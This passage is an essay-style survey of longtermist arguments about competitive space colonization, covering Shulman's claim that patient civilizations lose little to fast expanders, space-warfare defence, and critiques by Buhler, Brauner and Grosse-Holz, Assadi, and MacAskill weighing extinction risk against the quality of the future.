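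Attackers could also launch relativistic kill vehicles, solid projectiles that steer toward their targets at close to the speed of light. In a 2026 video about Millidge's analysis, 80,000 Hours says that one launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would give defenders about 250,000 years of warning if they saw the launch. A small sideways push would be enough to make it miss. Invasion ships are even less promising. Millidge explains, in an extract from his essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), that they have to carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel.

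Millidge concludes that attackers would spend more on such a war than they could gain from it. He says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. An anonymous review, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, argues that laser beams would spread out more than he claims, and that this strengthens the defence further.

Two equally mature galaxies are a favourable case for the defence, but Shulman's civilizations start out as close neighbours. A projectile crossing 10 light-years at 90% of the speed of light gives about one year of warning. Millidge himself thinks a young civilization would be highly vulnerable to a first strike. Distance would protect the Eudaimonians' remote galaxies much better than their home.

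The argument from cost also depends on what the attackers want. Sandberg assumes that owners can keep their resources because they could threaten to destroy them, leaving an invader with a loss. This threat should deter Locusts who want fuel for further expansion, but it would not deter those who enjoy destruction. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources.

Even a successful defence could use a lot of resources. The most efficient large structures, such as Dyson swarms, are easy targets because they surround stars and can't dodge. Defenders could take hydrogen out of their stars and scatter it among billions of moving habitats, but they would get less use out of the energy. They might also have to keep up an arms race, because Locusts, in Carlsmith's picture, are happy to keep building weapons, whereas two ordinary rivals could agree to build fewer.

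Vacuum decay is a separate danger. Physicists have speculated that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If someone triggered a change to a more stable one, it would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The reader who put defence dominance at 80% also thought, based on what well-informed people had said, that advanced civilizations were about 40% likely to be able to do this. It could be possible even if conquest is not, because it doesn't require capturing any resources. A small group could threaten it, or carry it out because its values favoured doing so, and the only real protection would be to stop everyone from trying. Both percentages are personal guesses, but a 40% chance that vacuum decay can be triggered makes the 80% chance of defence dominance much less reassuring.

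### What a Locust universe might contain

How much the Eudaimonians' defeat would matter depends on what the Locusts are like, and Carlsmith doubts that a universe taken over by Locusts would be completely worthless. He points out on ForeCast that real locusts are not very competitive, since they eat crops without planning ahead and can't build spaceships. The winner of a race across the universe would need to be extremely intelligent, understand science deeply and have very advanced technology.

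Such minds might also be conscious. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. If so, a Locust universe would contain a great deal of consciousness. Such a universe might also be as varied as an ecosystem instead of repeating one design everywhere. He is less hopeful about pleasure, beauty and kindness to the weak, and shares Bostrom's worry that competition would remove them. There could also be a lot of suffering, and he considers a very bad outcome plausible enough that nobody should just let the competition run.

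He also concedes that Locusts are an extreme case. Out of all possible values, he picked the ones that cause the most trouble for strategy-stealing, and real competition might never produce rivals that extreme. But he thinks competition pushes civilizations toward such values, since those that come to value growth and power for their own sake may gain an advantage. How far it pushes them depends on how long it lasts. He told ForeCast that if competition ended before it had removed every other motive, there might still be some hope that the winners would go on to do something good.

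## What the argument means for extinction risk and for shaping values

Shulman says little about what anyone should do if he is right. Near the start of his post, he notes that if the Locusts inevitably took almost everything, nobody could do much to prevent astronomical waste, whereas an even split in which neither side burned any resources could be half as good as a universe that the Eudaimonians had to themselves. He does not rank existential risks or compare preventing extinction with improving the values of those who survive. Other writers have taken up both questions, and a few cite Shulman.

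### What survival is worth

A simple product makes the conditional point easier to use. Let *p* be the chance that a civilization survives long enough to expand, and *g* the share of the reachable universe that then goes to people or machines with good values. Let *u* be the fraction of those resources that the race leaves unburned, and *w* the value that their owners make from each unit, where 1 is the best anyone could do. As a fraction of the best possible future, the expected value is

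*V* = *p* × *g* × *u* × *w*.

A low value for any factor reduces the benefit of raising the others. The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point fall in extinction risk when *w* is 1. Its last column uses the 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg estimate are reachable at 99% of the speed of light.

| Share held by good values | Fraction left unburned | Gain, as a share of the best possible future | Equivalent in galaxies |
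|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.0001% | 4,100 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5% | 20.5 million |

The same reduction in risk is worth 5,000 times as much with a share of 50% as with a share of 0.01%. The middle row uses the earlier example of colonists who stop every fiftieth of the way and burn everything at each stop. Even 4,100 galaxies would be enormously valuable by present-day standards, so extinction would still be important if the share were tiny. The small share would matter mostly to someone choosing between different ways of helping the distant future.

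The product counts Locust territory as worth nothing, but Shulman allows that it might be worse than nothing. In that case it matters where the Locusts come from. Write *r* for the value of each unit of resources that they hold. If they are aliens who would take the whole universe in humanity's absence, the gain from survival, per unit of probability, is

*g*(*uw* − *r*).

If they would descend from humanity, extinction would stop them as well, and the gain is

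*guw* + (1 − *g*)*r*.

Suppose the Eudaimonians come from Earth, hold half the universe and burn nothing, and Locust territory is as bad as theirs is good, so *r* is −1. If the Locusts are aliens, humanity's survival is worth twice what the table shows, because the Locusts cannot ruin the galaxies humanity settles. If the Locusts also come from Earth, the two halves cancel out and survival is worth nothing. If the Eudaimonians then held only 0.01% of the universe, survival would be a disaster. The size of their share therefore matters most to people who fear that humanity's own descendants will be the Locusts.

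### Who holds power when expansion begins

On Shulman's account, the probes' original goals survive the race, and so does something close to the original division of power, as Hanson noted in his comment about the initial frontier. It therefore matters who launches the first probes, which it hardly would if competition eventually removed every value except the desire to expand. A dictator's instructions would last as well as anyone else's. With an 80% chance of survival and no burning, moving one percentage point of starting power from Locusts to Eudaimonians would add 0.8% of the best possible future, or about 33 million galaxies. When the two sides start equal, that is somewhat more than the gain from cutting extinction risk by one point.

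The comparison leaves out how hard either change is to bring about. Values that people adopt today would also have to last until expansion begins. Paul Christiano, in a 2013 essay against moral advocacy, guessed that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values. On that view, the people in charge when expansion begins have most of the influence that is so valuable under Shulman's argument.

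It might then seem best for people with good values to gather as much power as they can. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) on improving the futures in which humanity survives, gives one argument for concentrating power and then several against. For the argument in favour, suppose the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to turn out anywhere between 0 and 1. If different groups settle the factors independently, the expected value is 1/32. If one decision-maker settles them all and does equally well or badly on each, it is 1/6, although each factor still averages 1/2.

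MacAskill finds this intriguing, but he distrusts it because centralized power has a terrible record. People who seek power for good ends may change once they have it, or may have misjudged their own motives. They also provoke opposition, since a larger share for them leaves less for everyone else.

A small share may also be worth more than it looks if its owners can trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the third essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that most people want an ordinary, pleasant utopia, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works only because the majority is easily satisfied. Groups that all want as many galaxies as possible have much less to gain from trading with one another, and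 Locusts, who want to burn the galaxies, would be even worse trading partners.

Bargaining also allows threats. If suffering counts for 100 times as much as happiness, and 1% of all resources is used to carry out the worst possible threats, the future as a whole becomes worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that concentrated power would make it less likely that anyone with the right values took part in the bargaining.

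### Whether concern about suffering can wait

The Eudaimonians stay competitive by postponing what they care about. Jim Buhler, who has written a series of posts on which values space colonization would favour, cites Shulman and accepts that selection against wanting happiness may be very weak. He finds some of Shulman's assumptions poorly supported, however, and argues that concern about suffering is different, because a civilization with that concern would have to prevent some kinds of suffering while it was still expanding.

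Buhler measures the handicap with a "disvalue penalty", the amount of harm, by its own standards, that an agent would have to be responsible for to create as much value as it could. Suppose expanding at full speed causes one unit of suffering for every ten units of value. People who care about both happiness and suffering then face a penalty of one tenth, which gives them a reason to be careful. People who value happiness but don't mind suffering face no penalty. They can expand at once, and Buhler expects them to end up with more of the universe. He calls this the "upside-focused colonist curse".

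Buhler considers Shulman's reply, that the careful group could expand first and deal with suffering later, and gives several reasons why it could not. The group would have to work out how to avoid a terrible conflict before it met its rivals. If it used minds capable of suffering as tools for expansion, the harm would happen during the expansion. And a civilization that cares about suffering would lose more if somebody corrupted its goals, so it would put more resources into protecting them early on. Buhler adds that people who care most about suffering today often doubt that anyone should colonize space, so a race to expand that selects against this doubt may also select against concern for suffering. These people could join the faster group and argue for caution from inside, but he expects the group to push out anyone who slowed it down much.

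Buhler does not estimate how much time all this would cost. The answer depends heavily on whether the cost comes once or at every step, as a simple calculation shows. Take two civilizations in static space, as before, both flying at almost the speed of light. If the Eudaimonians start *t* years late and their home is *D* light-years from the Locusts, their share of distant space is about

½(1 − *t*/*D*).

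When two neighbours are 10 light-years apart, one that starts a year late ends up with 45%, one that starts five years late with 25%, and one that starts ten years late with nothing. When they are 10,000 light-years apart, one that spends a century on careful planning loses only 1% of its half. The loss from a delay does not grow as the race goes on, unlike the loss from a speed penalty.

The Eudaimonians could probably do most of their planning for conflict once, since every probe can carry a copy of the plan. Making sure that the probes' own software does not suffer could put them at a lasting disadvantage. In Shulman's example, data makes up about a thousandth of a probe. If humane software made the data 1% larger, the probes would be slower by one part in 100,000, and Locusts who started 10 light-years away would enclose the Eudaimonians at a distance of only a million light-years. Nobody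 knows whether humane software would be larger or slower at all. But if the two groups start close together, even a very small lasting disadvantage would be enough to make Buhler right.

Shulman had answered a similar worry in the comments under his post. A reader suggested that the probes might be sentient and might feel as if they were starving to death when they ran out of energy. Shulman replied that probes would be mostly engines, fuel and impact protection, which leaves less room for computation, and that factories and weapons would not contain much computation either. The reader thought the programs that ran the factories might still suffer, but conceded that the original worry was perhaps somewhat too pessimistic. Shulman added that even if those programs were about as badly off as possible, so many more resources would eventually go to happiness that his conclusion would hardly change.

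This reply gives a reason to think that total suffering during the expansion would be small compared with the total happiness afterwards, but it does not show that a civilization determined to prevent that suffering could keep up with one that ignored it.

Another of Shulman's replies is closer to Buhler's point. The same reader worried that wealthy settlers would fill their private utopias with simulated creatures that suffered for entertainment. Shulman expected that if minds descended from humans were in charge, many of them would spend a little to ease their consciences, as people do when they buy carbon offsets or once did when they bought indulgences from the Catholic Church. They could create some hedonium with very few extra resources, and a passionate minority could make up for a much larger quantity of unpleasant simulations, because those wouldn't be designed to maximize suffering.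 He also expected opposition to cruelty to keep growing, and imagined programs that enjoyed acting out pain without feeling it.

Offsets can wait until the race is over, so a civilization that accepts them can postpone much of its concern about suffering. It still has to protect its goals, because it would never create the offsets if those goals were corrupted. Offsets don't help people who believe that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for severe suffering, so those people face the full handicap that Buhler describes.

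Buhler is deeply uncertain how strong the effect is, but he concludes that if rapid expansion favours indifference to suffering in humans and aliens alike, a human takeover of space may be little better than an alien one, and preventing human extinction matters less. In the first formula above, *r* gets closer to *uw* and the gain shrinks towards zero. He also thinks that people who care about the long-run future should give more attention to risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, because whoever ends up in control will probably create happiness without encouragement but may do little to prevent suffering. People could, for example, start designing safeguards now against near misses, in which a system built to pursue good goals goes slightly wrong and produces something horrible.

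One of Buhler's readers questioned whether those who care about suffering would lose, because they might be more willing than anyone else to trigger vacuum decay. Buhler replied that he had not really considered this, but he thought selection for such values would be less straightforward.

### Whether the future is better with humanity in it

Buhler's first conclusion is aimed at an argument that Brauner and Grosse-Holz make in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They argue that space colonization by humanity's descendants would probably be better than colonization by anyone else. They expect people's considered values to depend partly on human culture and the human brain, and so to overlap more with the values of humanity's descendants than with those of aliens. This gives even pessimists a reason to prevent extinction if somebody else would otherwise settle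 the same galaxies.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly argue that powerful future agents might share some of the values that people today would hold after careful reflection, or might be indifferent to them, but are much less likely to want exactly the opposite. They therefore expect more resources to go into deliberately creating happiness than misery. They are less sure about accidental harm. Future agents might create huge numbers of sentient "tools", such as digital workers or simulated minds for experiments, and these could far outnumber the agents. A little concern for the tools' welfare could do a great deal of good, but the argument works only if at least some future agents have that concern.

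In an appendix, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether natural selection will eventually remove all concern for others. They cite Shulman's claim that agents who want to create value would be only very slightly disadvantaged in a race to colonize space, and Christiano's argument that selection favours patience over selfishness. They add that future generations might form a singleton and stop the selection. They conclude only that a considerable amount of concern for others will probably survive.

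Some people would prevent extinction even if they expected the future to be bad, because they think wiser descendants could decide not to colonize space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this argument little weight. Descendants wise and unselfish enough to decide against colonizing space would probably have done it fairly well anyway, and those most likely to do terrible things would go ahead. In their model, where the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, the option to leave the decision to descendants adds only 0.07.

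They conclude that reducing extinction risk is positive on most views that add up welfare, and close to neutral for someone who cares far more about preventing suffering than creating happiness. Critics who doubt that the future's expected value is positive point to factory farming and humanity's long history of cruelty. Past moral progress has mostly helped other humans, but the future may contain vast numbers of small digital minds with no political power. These critics would shift effort from preventing extinction to improving future lives. They do not need to dispute Shulman's argument, because it applies equally to spreading something bad, which would also take few extra resources beyond those needed to spread at all.

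### How much of the best possible future to expect

Even people with good values might not get to act on them. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over land.

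Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If preventing it requires at least one of these, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail to appear. For example, if each has a 50% chance of failing to appear, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. Assadi does not endorse particular numbers.

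Assadi credits Shulman with the first argument he knows of that groups could compete hard for a while and act on their values once they were safe. He treats it as part of the case for defence, so in his scheme patience is useful only if patient groups can eventually stop competing. The expansion of space might let them stop by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another, though only after tens of billions of years. Assadi thinks the loss of value through competition could count as an existential risk, but that trying to prevent it may be futile or dangerous. Choosing to resist competition may achieve little if competition shapes history more than choices do, and a world government strong enough to stop it could become a permanent tyranny.

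Competition is only one reason MacAskill expects the future to fall far short of its potential. In a supplement written with Philip Trammell, he approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives, which they call Flourishing. Flourishing roughly corresponds to *g* × *u* × *w*. MacAskill suggests that the chance of survival is above 80% and that Flourishing is below 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value, while raising Flourishing to 100% would add 72%. An increase of one percentage point in Flourishing would add eight times as much value as the same increase in the chance of survival.

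An even split without waste would allow a value of up to 50%. If Flourishing is only 10%, the Eudaimonians in that case must be getting only a fifth of the possible value from their half. Forethought explains the low figure similarly, arguing that a future could be wonderful in most ways and still lose most of its value because its inhabitants were wrong about, for example, which digital minds to create or how to treat them. MacAskill had earlier put the value given survival at less than 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, and after further analysis settled on 5% to 10%. These figures are judgments about a very long chain of uncertain questions and could easily be wrong by a large factor.

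MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the worlds in which someone prevents extinction are likely to be worse than average. In their example, humanity is equally likely to be in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. If someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is the badly run one. Expected Flourishing is then 1.9% rather than 10%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth as much as it would be in an average world.

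They still place Flourishing and survival only "in the same ballpark of priority". They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but also 10 to 100 times harder to improve, so these roughly cancel out. Flourishing has the larger scale, but they are too unsure about how much anyone can do to put it clearly ahead.

None of these estimates relies on Shulman's post. MacAskill links to it only in a list of topics for further research, next to one of Buhler's posts. In that list, MacAskill asks whether evolution will leave power with those who value expansion for its own sake, or whether almost any ideology will pursue expansion as a means to its other goals and do just as well at it.
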